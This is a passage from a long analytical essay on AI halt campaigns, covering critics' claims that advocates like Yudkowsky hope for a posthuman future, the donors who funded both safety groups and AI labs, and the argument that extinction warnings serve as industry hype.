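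It is harder to argue that Yudkowsky and Soares kept their views secret, because MIRI published both footnotes itself. In early 2024 H.F., an Effective Altruism Forum contributor, already cited Yudkowsky as someone who wanted AI development stopped but would not say that AGI should never exist. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to its position, which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". That wording leaves open the possibility that better methods would change the conclusion. Even the passages Torres quotes from Yudkowsky and Soares include a statement that the alignment problem "is possible to solve in principle". Torres can fairly say that the book tells readers too little about what Yudkowsky and Soares hope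 for, but those readers could have found out from MIRI's website.

### Yudkowsky on being replaced

Yudkowsky has spoken more freely than MIRI does in its publications. Konstantinou quotes his 1998 declaration, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", made when he was a teenager trying to bring about superintelligence. He said he did not know whether the new minds would improve human beings or take them apart for their atoms, but that he would side with the machines either way. He later decided that a superintelligence would kill everyone unless people gave it the right values, and he has warned about it ever since.

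In his recent remarks, Yudkowsky is more selective about which machines he would side with. According to the Truthdig review, he told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram in late 2024 that being replaced by a better organism did not worry him, and that his concern was "that the organism won't be better". This closely fits Torres's interpretation. Yudkowsky has a standard for acceptable successors, and he expects the machines that companies are building now to fail it.

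Yudkowsky went further in an exchange with Daniel Faggella, whom Torres calls an outright extinctionist. He said that if "sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable way" to create godlike superintelligences that care about each other, are aware of the world and have fun, he would ultimately make the trade. He added that we don't actually face this trade-off.

The proviso matters for judging what Yudkowsky is trying to bring about. Someone who says they would kill one person to save five is ranking two outcomes, and may work hard to keep anyone from having to choose between them. Yudkowsky thinks AI companies are about to sacrifice humanity and get nothing of value in return. His answer to Faggella therefore gives him no reason to support them, and it isn't evidence that he is secretly working towards that sacrifice.

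But the ranking remains even with the proviso. In the case he describes, refusing the trade would presumably let people go on living without ever producing such beings, and he would still make the trade. Anyone who believes that no successor, however good, could justify killing the people now alive disagrees with him about something basic. A campaigner could reasonably consider this disagreement before letting him decide when a halt should end.

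The remark also complicates Torres's classification. In the October 2026 essay, Torres distinguishes people who want posthumans to be transformed versions of us from "AI successionists", who would hand the future to machines with no evolutionary relation to us. Torres gives Yudkowsky as an example of a pro-extinctionist who is not an AI successionist. Yet Yudkowsky's answer to Faggella does not require the godlike beings to have once been human.

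In another conversation that Torres quotes, Yudkowsky looks forward to "a glorious transhumanist future". He asks whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once parents could have transhuman ones, and compares doing so to deliberately having a severely disabled child. He imagines "beings of light" enjoying themselves in a Sun-powered computing fabric, and suggests that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the whole planet as a park.

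Torres takes the park as a callous proposal to get rid of us, but a milder reading is possible. Yudkowsky presents the park as something people might want out of sentiment, apparently as an alternative to using up the planet, and he doesn't say anyone would die. In the same passage he sees "the case for letting an existing person choose" eternal youth without brain upgrades, which is hard to reconcile with killing people who refuse to change. His doubts about ordinary children suggest that our species could end more slowly. If parents stopped having them, our species would dwindle to the people who had declined the upgrades, and terminal extinction could follow without violence.

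Yudkowsky says in this conversation that such a future was "always the point" for everyone who had long been involved. As a founder of the field, he is a good source on what his early colleagues hoped for, but a much poorer one on what someone who joined a protest group in 2025 hopes for. Even Soares's views are less clear than the joint authorship suggests. The footnote about enhancing human minds names both him and Yudkowsky, but the remarks about replacement and sacrifice are Yudkowsky's alone.

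### Whether alignment means utopia

Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, extends the argument to AI safety, the research field that Yudkowsky helped found. Torres argues that the field's ultimate aims are "broadly pro-extinctionist", because the people who shaped it defined its central problem in terms of a posthuman utopia.

Torres's argument starts with early transhumanists, who thought they would need genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including superintelligence, to reach the future they wanted. They soon realised that the same technologies could destroy the world, through accidents or malicious use. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in *Wired* that society should give up whole fields of research. Torres says Bostrom and Yudkowsky found this unacceptable because it would also mean giving up the posthuman future. Torres then substitutes Bostrom's 2002 definition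 of existential risk into the definition of alignment. If an existential catastrophe is whatever prevents the posthuman future, and alignment means ensuring that superintelligence does not cause such a catastrophe, then an "aligned" superintelligence is one that brings about this utopia, and any other is "misaligned".

The substitution works only for people who use both terms this way. Suppose a superintelligence cured diseases, switched itself off when asked, and never helped anyone become posthuman. If its makers intended this, it would be aligned in the usual sense but misaligned by Torres's definition, because it would not bring about the utopia. A researcher who would be satisfied with such a machine is working on a different problem from the one Torres describes.

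Torres partly allows for this by limiting the essay's claim to the field "as traditionally conceived" by researchers such as Yudkowsky, which does not automatically include everyone who now works on safety. The limit is necessary because people have changed how they use the words "alignment" and "safety". In his blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger recalls a researcher who claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. Bostrom's 2002 concept of existential risk is therefore weak evidence of what someone who trains a company's chatbot to follow instructions wants for humanity.

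Torres has evidence that some well-known Rationalists still hold the traditional hopes. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) quotes an open letter from the writer Scott Alexander to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Alexander favours giving scientists the time and resources to solve alignment, and rejects a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI as "consigning us to a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The letter confirms that Alexander wants superintelligence eventually. The quoted passage does not mention posthumans, and Torres's conclusion that Alexander is a pro-extinctionist like Yudkowsky needs other evidence.

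H.F.'s post gives a rough idea of how common such hopes were among effective altruists in early 2024. H.F. described a world in which humans remained the dominant intelligent species for more than ten thousand years, without AGI, mind uploading or other transhumanist projects. Most of the effective altruists H.F. had talked to thought this future undesirable or less good than it could be. But the scenario also ruled out radical life extension and significant progress in narrow AI, and no one in it lived more than about a century, so someone could dislike it because they wanted to live longer or hoped for better medicine. The conversations were also informal, and most of the people H.F. talked to were probably not campaigning for a halt.

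### The aims of other halt advocates

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It expresses none of Yudkowsky's cosmic ambition. Its stated concerns include economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control, as well as extinction. People who survived but had no power under benevolent posthumans would still have suffered several of these harms.

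The Statement is poor evidence of any signatory's final aims. The words "not lifted before" set minimum conditions for lifting the prohibition, but they don't require anyone to lift it once scientists and the public are satisfied, so a person who wants a permanent ban can sign. Yudkowsky could sign too, because the text doesn't rule out building superintelligence after those conditions are met.

The condition about public support also weakens the claim that a conditional halt serves the posthuman project. Torres writes that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligence or any other digital posthumans to take over. Torres cites no survey, and the figure is plainly rhetorical. But if it is even roughly right, the public would not agree to lift the prohibition, and the Statement would act as a permanent ban unless very many people changed their minds. Torres notes that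 some people expect this. According to Torres, Coxon hinted in an interview with the broadcaster Jon Stewart that the public would eventually change its mind, and Stewart flatly rejected the idea.

Tegmark and Aguirre, who lead the institute, have each written at length about the future. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark writes enthusiastically about life spreading through the cosmos, which Torres regards as typical of the TESCREAL vision. He also describes a dozen possible outcomes of advanced AI. In one, machines replace humans who have come to see them as worthy descendants, which would be terminal extinction without final extinction. Tegmark offers these outcomes for discussion and does not adopt this one as his goal. The book shows that he was comfortable considering humanity's replacement eight years before the Statement, but not that he supports a prohibition in order to achieve it.

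Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) instead argues that people should "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build powerful AI tools that remain under human control. He most wants to prevent systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence. A tool might have a high degree of one or two of these, but not all three. Gebru and Torres would probably find this too permissive, since a very general tool may still lack a defined task to test it against. But a future in which people remain in charge and use tools is an alternative to the posthuman utopia, so a critic who judged Aguirre by this essay would have little reason to group him with Yudkowsky.

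PauseAI's two conditions, safety and democratic control, do not commit its members to a posthuman future. A member who hopes to upload their mind and a member who wants their children to grow up as people always have could both fully support the demand, so Torres's argument from aims cannot be used to classify PauseAI as a whole.

Krueger's stated concern is also narrower than Yudkowsky's. In a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he explains "existential safety" as reducing the risk of human extinction. He argues that competing developers have too little incentive to pay for it, because safety is expensive and everyone shares the benefit, and that alignment alone does not solve these problems. A successful alignment technique would therefore not be enough for him, whereas in the tradition Torres describes, alignment makes utopia possible. Krueger's definition leaves open whether "human extinction"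 includes our species disappearing after posthumans have arrived. Ordinary usage suggests that it does, but Torres's complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares is that they do not use "extinction" in the ordinary way.

The computer scientist Stephen Casper fits Torres's account least well. Casper told Liron Shapira, who hosts the programme *Doom Debates*, that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Shapira, who already campaigns for a pause, begged him not to add this to the list of demands. Someone who wanted to stop AI capabilities from advancing so that alignment could catch up would not also try to stop alignment research. Casper's position therefore rules out the motive that Torres most often attributes to halt advocates, though it does not show what future he hopes for.

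### When final aims affect the ban

The most practical reply to Torres is that a ban on large training runs would stop the same runs whatever its supporters hope to build later. Konstantinou comes close to making this argument. He rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's transhumanism, doubts their certainty about extinction, and finds several of their arguments unconvincing. Soares has compared the situation to being in a car speeding towards a cliff, and Konstantinou thinks people with other reasons for alarm may still want to stop the car. He suggests that people worried about the economy, the environment or extinction could work together, although "the details matter".

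The reply is right about the training runs that everyone in such a coalition wants to prohibit, but the coalition's members may disagree about what to allow during the halt. Alexander wants scientists to spend the time solving alignment, while Casper wants that research to stop too. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to develop ways of enhancing human intelligence, including uploading, which Torres would see as a step towards replacing our species. A treaty that covered only computer chips could ignore the dispute over enhancement, but its drafters would still have to decide whether to exempt experiments described as safety research. A company that wanted to keep working on powerful models would have an incentive to describe its work that way.

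The intended length of the halt also affects how governments would enforce it. Konstantinou points out that AI needs less and less computing power for the same work, and that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. A future superintelligence might therefore run in a data centre too small for inspectors to find. Watching the largest facilities could be enough for a halt of a few years. Over many decades, governments might have to monitor ever smaller machines, and Konstantinou worries that people who are nearly certain of extinction could use that certainty to justify total surveillance. This problem is at least as serious for Torres, who wants a permanent ban, as for Yudkowsky.

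Halt advocates' different aims would lead them to disagree about ending the halt. Suppose governments have enforced a halt for fifteen years, and an international panel reports a method of control that has worked in every trial. If Yudkowsky and Soares accepted the result, they would have good reason to want building to resume, since they think it would be tragic never to build superintelligence. PauseAI would ask whether the new systems would be under democratic control. Konstantinou would ask whose orders the systems would follow, because he is less afraid that alignment will fail than that it will succeed and leave extremely powerful AI serving a few chief executives, investors and military leaders. Torres would refuse to end the halt, because even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could lead to the end of our species.

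The hopes of the panel's judges would matter too. If Torres is right that nobody can ever control a superintelligence, strict and honest judges would never approve one. The danger would come from judges who wanted superintelligence so much that they accepted weak evidence of safety. A judge who thought never building it would be a tragedy would feel more pressure to approve one than a judge who thought humanity could do perfectly well without it.

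Campaigners can postpone this argument by agreeing on a text like the Statement, which specifies when the prohibition must stay in place but not whether it should ever end. A treaty would have to be more specific. If the ban expired every ten years unless governments renewed it, supporters of a permanent ban would have to win every vote. If it continued until all the parties agreed to end it, a single government could keep it in force, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have to persuade every government to get the superintelligence they eventually want.

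## Where the halt campaigns came from and who pays for them

People who feared AGI helped start the companies that are now trying to build it. They introduced founders to investors, put in their own money, and persuaded engineers that the technology was possible. Several of today's halt campaigns came out of the same circles, and some of the same donors have funded both the companies and the campaigns. In the Palladium essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that the movement sped up the research it wanted to slow. Gebru and Torres's history of the AGI race covers many of the same people. These early supporters' role could mean that they wanted AGI, or that they badly misjudged what their warnings would do.

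### Thiel, MIRI and DeepMind

Yudkowsky began his career trying to build AGI. During that period, in 2000, he founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. Peter Thiel started funding it in 2005, according to a book about Sam Altman quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*. MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, updated in April 2026, puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000. It lists the foundation among past donors, meaning those who gave less than $500 in the previous five years.

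In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build AGI, when few investors took the idea seriously. All three had some connection to Yudkowsky. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with more than 80 people for *The New York Times*, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time) and became DeepMind's first major investor.

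Blockworks, a newsletter that draws on the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's research, reports that the firm paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind in December 2010. The price suggests that Yudkowsky's introduction mattered a great deal, because founders with other offers would probably not have sold so much of their company for that sum. Google later bought DeepMind for $650 million.

Landau-Taylor also calls Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a leading donor to AI safety, a "critical early investor" in DeepMind. Tallinn objected to a similar statement in an online thread headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He wrote that his fund missed the first funding round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

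DeepMind's founders took the dangers of AGI seriously and thought this qualified them to build it. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the goal was "to mitigate the downsides", not to eliminate or pause the technology. When they sold to Google, the founders insisted on an independent ethics board. Their warnings also attracted money. Around 2012, Elon Musk told Hassabis that he planned to settle Mars in case of disaster on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the work.

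### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a part in OpenAI's beginnings. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at an FLI conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Landau-Taylor says Yudkowsky's arguments explicitly inspired the founding team. Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had been an avid reader of Yudkowsky.

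Metz and colleagues give more weight to a quarrel between billionaires. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Google's Larry Page described a future in which people would merge with machines and the best of many competing intelligences would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page accused him of favouring his own species. Musk was also angry at having lost DeepMind to Google. A few weeks later he had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and they founded OpenAI by the end of the year. Fear of AGI was plainly one of Musk's motives, but so was his rivalry with Page, which effective altruists did not cause.

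Effective altruists made their main contribution to OpenAI in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, directed $30 million to what was then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI valued the endorsement more than the money. The dates support him, since OpenAI was already more than a year old and would raise $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. The grant gave OpenAI the approval of people who might otherwise have opposed it.

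The movement played a much larger part in Anthropic's founding. Dario Amodei, who had ties to effective altruism, led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI and disliked how commercial the company was becoming. Metz and colleagues report that he and others asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left in 2021 to build AI the way effective altruists thought it should be built, under tight controls. His sister Daniela, who is married to Karnofsky, left with him.

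Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million that year, according to Anthropic. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the $580 million second round, as SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported. About $500 million of it came from FTX, by Landau-Taylor's account, and Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's second-largest donor until his arrest for fraud later that year. Amazon and Google committed $6 billion between them in 2023, after donors who feared AGI had led Anthropic's first two rounds.

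### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, he said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman is a strong witness for critics of AI safety because he was there when OpenAI began. But he was replying to a man who had been accusing him of endangering everyone alive, and he had good reason to enjoy the irony of crediting that man with speeding up AGI.

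Metz and colleagues confirm the part about DeepMind. For OpenAI, Altman is a good source on his own reasons but a weaker one on Musk's. The claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone is much harder to defend. In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students showed that a neural network could recognise common objects with surprising accuracy. They then auctioned themselves to the technology companies. DeepMind dropped out early, Microsoft gave up, and Google won at $44 million while Baidu was still bidding. These companies were competing for a technique that visibly worked, and they would probably have done so without Yudkowsky's writing.

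Hinton has since signed FLI's statement against superintelligence. He did at least as much as Yudkowsky to make modern AI possible, and he came to it through academic research on neural networks. A critic who objects to Yudkowsky because he helped start the race would have to object to Hinton too, on grounds that have little to do with the seven ideologies.

### Landau-Taylor's case against the strategy

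Landau-Taylor has long socialized with Rationalists, but he sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. He also has no sympathy for the TESCREAL critics' concerns, and dismisses worry about algorithmic bias as a demand for censorship.

He argues that the movement spread the beliefs that superintelligence is achievable and would be supremely powerful, and that ambitious people acted on these beliefs by founding laboratories. The movement then helped staff those laboratories. From 2015 until 2022, he says, leaders of effective altruism openly backed sending talented people to the AI companies, and the heads of those companies spoke and recruited at the movement's conferences. After that the policy became contentious, though it did not entirely stop.

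Landau-Taylor says people saw early on that raising awareness of AGI might inspire others to build it faster. In 2013 he asked two leading Rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI at the time, why this would not happen. Both knew the argument and called that outcome entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh it. This account relies on his memory of private conversations, and he is using it to make a case.

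Landau-Taylor expects the same from governments. If campaigners convince Washington that AI will decide the future of humanity, he thinks, the United States will not ban it. It will develop AI for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies, probably with the same researchers. This is a serious objection to campaigning, especially by people who talk mainly about how powerful AI will become. Yudkowsky and Soares also tell governments that whoever builds superintelligence will die along with everyone else. An official who believed AI would be that powerful would have a reason to race unless they also believed this warning. By Landau-Taylor's account, the founders roughly accepted the claim about power but not the warning.

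Landau-Taylor also doubts that a delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and would handle AGI less competently in 2035 than in 2025. But many people who want a delay want it for alignment research, which can build on earlier results whether or not the government improves. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one commenter accepts that AI safety leaders made poor decisions, but expects dangerous AI to cause smaller disasters before it could cause extinction, and thinks slower development would leave time to learn from them.

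Landau-Taylor finds only one plan logically coherent, which is Yudkowsky's proposal to wait until people have greatly enhanced human intelligence. On wildly optimistic assumptions, Landau-Taylor estimates that the technology would take 25 years to develop and that the enhanced children would need another 25 to grow up and start their careers. He thinks it would really take a century or more, and that no worldwide ban could last that long.

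Landau-Taylor's essay is hard to reconcile with the view that halt advocates secretly want the race to continue. He describes their efforts as repeatedly backfiring. If they had wanted AGI built quickly, helping to start DeepMind and Anthropic would have been a success. He also suggests that some of them want power for themselves, since delay would give them time to acquire it. But that is a different accusation, and his evidence for it is mainly that people from the movement have risen to influential positions.

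### Who pays MIRI and the Future of Life Institute

MIRI publishes its donors' names and totals, and several of them, or the people behind them, also financed AGI companies.

| Donor to MIRI | Total given to MIRI | Money for AGI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | Directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | Invested in DeepMind's later rounds; led Anthropic's first |
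| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Thiel and his firm were DeepMind's first major investors |
| Alameda Research | $132,226 | Its founder, Bankman-Fried, led Anthropic's second round |

Open Philanthropy had already given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum page, so at most about $1.2 million of its total giving to MIRI came later. MIRI turned from technical research to campaigning for a halt only after that date. The largest effective altruist funder therefore paid mostly for MIRI's earlier attempts to solve alignment and for little of the campaign. Open Philanthropy may have given less because it disliked the campaign or because MIRI needed less money.

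Much of MIRI's other money comes from cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, has given $5.4 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page also lists three anonymous Ethereum investors, and it appears to rank donors by size. If so, MIRI's biggest donor is an anonymous investor who gave in 2018 and 2021, and Open Philanthropy is second. Another anonymous investor gave in 2026, when MIRI was openly demanding a halt, and judging by the ranking, the sum was between $1.6 million and $5.4 million. Nobody outside MIRI can check whether these anonymous donors also own shares in AI companies.

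FLI developed close to the same circle. Tallinn co-founded it in 2014, and Landau-Taylor describes it as an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded to popularise Yudkowsky's views. That description no longer fits its finances. In 2021 FLI had an endowment of $665.8 million, nearly all of it from a gift of cryptocurrency by Buterin, so it does not have to please other donors. It now funds other people's work, and has given MIRI $412,252 over the years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that FLI has also funded 30 projects through a programme for online media about AI safety, on which it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

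### PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI

Transformer's guide to the protest groups describes where their founders came from and whom they quarrel with, but gives no budgets. Transformer is also part of this funding network. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and that FLI funds its publisher.

PauseAI's leaders in the United States and Britain, Holly Elmore and Joseph Miller, have backgrounds in AI safety and effective altruism, though Elmore has become increasingly critical of both. The network's founder, Meindertsma, took the idea of a pause from FLI's 2023 open letter, so PauseAI's central demand comes from the safety movement regardless of who funds the group.

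ControlAI is harder to classify. It came out of Conjecture, whose head, Connor Leahy, had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a group that builds and releases language models, so ControlAI's origins are in AI development. But it is openly hostile to Open Philanthropy, the main source of money in AI safety. The explanation of its political strategy includes more than 500 words criticising the funder, which a group hoping for a grant would be unlikely to publish. ControlAI does have money from somewhere, since it hired a blimp to fly over the 2023 AI Safety Summit and pays popular YouTube channels to make videos. One of these drew 1.6 million views, while everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000.

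Of the halt campaigns, Stop AI is the furthest from the effective altruist community. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it after people had begun gathering around the hashtag "No AGI". PauseAI says the two men left to start their own group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law in protests. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah chairs the trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its public mission. Stop AI has also attacked Yudkowsky on social media. These attacks are evidence against the idea that effective altruists secretly steer the group.

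### What the history can establish

The history gives critics good reason to doubt the safety movement's judgement. DeepMind's founders thought that understanding the risks made them the right people to build AGI, and Anthropic's founders reasoned similarly a decade later. Both times, donors who feared AGI paid for another company to join the race. A critic asked to work with these donors could reasonably ask what they would do if a new group of trusted researchers wanted money to build AGI safely. Landau-Taylor says leading figures have since expressed regret for helping to start the laboratories, which is encouraging but doesn't commit them to refusing such a request.

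Funding can also make advocates cautious. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and a halt would presumably reduce the value of any shares they have kept. Someone hoping for a grant from them might ask for something milder than a halt, even without hearing from either man. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told The Washington Post, in the report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that helping the companies is not why safety advocates raise the alarm. But he saw a "real risk" that many advocates were "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

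MIRI shows little sign of this caution. The treaty it wants would stop Anthropic from training new frontier models, although people who gave money to MIRI also led both of Anthropic's early funding rounds. If those donors hoped to make MIRI more moderate, they failed. Kokotajlo's worry fits organisations that don't demand a halt better than it fits those that do, and a critic who distrusts the donors has most reason to examine the organisations that don't.

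A campaigner's history and funding can't settle whether they are sincere or whether they are right. Suppose a chemist helps to develop a pesticide and campaigns to ban it twenty years later. She may feel guilty, have seen new evidence, or own shares in a rival product. Her past is a good reason to ask about the shares, but someone would still have to test the pesticide to find out whether she is right. Likewise, what Yudkowsky did for DeepMind in 2010 doesn't determine whether a ban on superintelligence is wise.

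Thiel's case is a reason not to read too much into old donations. He funded Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind, and helped run the conference where their supporters met. But in September 2025, according to recordings that Gizmodo describes, he told an audience that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

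## Whether extinction warnings help the AI industry

Gebru, Bender, Hanna and many others argue that warnings of extinction advertise AI as powerful and so help the companies that build it. Some critics call this "criti-hype", a word the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as Richard Seymour explains in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Thiel's hostility to Yudkowsky is some evidence against this argument, but he is only one investor. If the critics are right, halt advocates may be helping the companies they want to stop, regardless of who funds them or what future they hope for.

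### The hype charge at its strongest

Critics sometimes accuse people who warn of extinction of lying. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, Seymour wrote on X that the risk was "100 percent bullshit" and that the industry had used it for years "as a PR game". Phillips (2026) quotes the post in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* to disagree with it. In his Jacobin essay, however, Seymour said he did not doubt the good faith of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who publicly supported Coxon.

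*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes a stronger case, which does not depend on anyone lying. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that a warning can be alarmist and also work as an advertisement. Investors who value a company at a trillion dollars have to believe that it sells something extraordinarily powerful, and a machine that could end civilisation sounds that powerful. Customers may conclude that such a machine can at least handle routine tasks like answering email. Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", so evidence that a campaigner is sincere does not refute his argument.

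The charge combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- Warnings make AI look powerful, which attracts money.
- Warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing.
- Warnings shift the blame for that harm from companies to machines.

Gebru has made all three arguments. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she says the industry's talk of extinction contains a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connects this message to the share offerings OpenAI and Anthropic were then planning and the defence contracts they wanted.

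The head of an AI company could use this message to explain why his company should build the machine, but it does not suit a halt advocate, who wants nobody to build it. But Gebru's examples include FLI's 2023 pause letter, and she names Jaan Tallinn together with Musk and Thiel as billionaires who put money into AI while talking about their fear of it. That is a fair description of Tallinn but a poor one of most people who signed the letter.

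### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors and the pause letter

FLI's 2023 letter cited work by critics of AI as support, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the risks of large language models. Within days, the four published a statement distancing themselves from the letter.

According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they supported several recommendations in FLI's letter, including watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed these themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good proposals. They objected in particular to the letter's concern with "powerful digital minds", which they called imagined.

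Mitchell gave further reasons in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4, a practical objection that a supporter of a pause could share. She also said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". She added that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have.

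Reuters described the Musk Foundation as a major donor to FLI. Musk signed the letter, and by October 2026 Gebru was naming him alongside Altman and Amodei as an industry leader. Mitchell's suspicion looks well founded in Musk's case. It is less convincing for FLI as a whole, because nearly all of its endowment had come from Buterin two years before the letter. It does not fit Meindertsma, since the letter gave him the idea for PauseAI. The signatories included both people about to compete in the AI race and people who wanted to end it, and the four authors criticised the text without distinguishing between them.

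Their response set a pattern for later disputes. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but refused to support it, because they thought the harm done by its reasons would outweigh the good done by its recommendations. A halt advocate will not win over someone who thinks this way by adding a paragraph about bias or labour to a petition about extinction.

### Insiders who build and outsiders who want to stop

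Bender and Hanna developed the charge in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) reprints the book's main claim that "Doomers" and "Boosters" are two sides of the same coin, an image Gebru and Torres also use. Bender and Hanna say both sides believe that the development of AI is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will be beneficial in the end "if we play our cards right".

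Halt advocates share only part of this belief. They cannot think AI development is inevitable, because they campaign to prevent it, and Krueger chose the name Evitable to make that point. They disagree with one another, as Yudkowsky and Stop AI do, about whether the result could ever be beneficial. But they all accept that the companies may build something autonomous and very powerful if nobody stops them. Bender and Hanna's description fits a chief executive who warns about AI while building it much better than it fits a Stop AI protester.

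Seymour writes mainly about insiders and explains why people who fear extinction would keep building AI. "The risk is the justification," he says. By this reasoning, if conscientious people do not develop AI with proper constraints, worse people will develop it without them. DeepMind's founders reasoned this way in 2010, and so did Anthropic's in 2021. Halt advocates reject this argument for building, so Seymour's explanation does not apply to Yudkowsky or PauseAI, although his essay's standfirst includes the broader claim that the "extinction fantasy" distracts from real damage.

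In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport also criticizes the companies. He asks readers to imagine that Ford published a report saying its pickup trucks might burst into flames, then said it could do nothing because less cautious manufacturers existed. Newport calls such communication "doom trolling". The comparison works because Ford could stop selling the trucks. A campaigner demanding a recall would be doing something quite different, even if she described the fires in the same words.

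Ball does not make this distinction in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. He says the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on the public, and lists Yudkowsky and Soares among those who have told it, along with Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Hinton. Yet his example of an early warning, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Krueger made a similar objection in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca. He called the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false" because the concern is decades old, but allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate it to promote a product.

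Krueger is right that the companies did not invent the fear of extinction. The fear is older than they are, but that does not show it is independent of them, since people who held it helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The warnings therefore helped bring about the companies, which is a different problem from the one Ball describes.

### Whether warnings bring in money

Musk's investment in DeepMind and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky are the best evidence that a warning can attract money and founders. But both concern the early history of those companies, when a company that wanted to build AGI had little to show anyone except an argument about how important AGI would be. Investors today can look at a company's revenue, its customers and what its models do.

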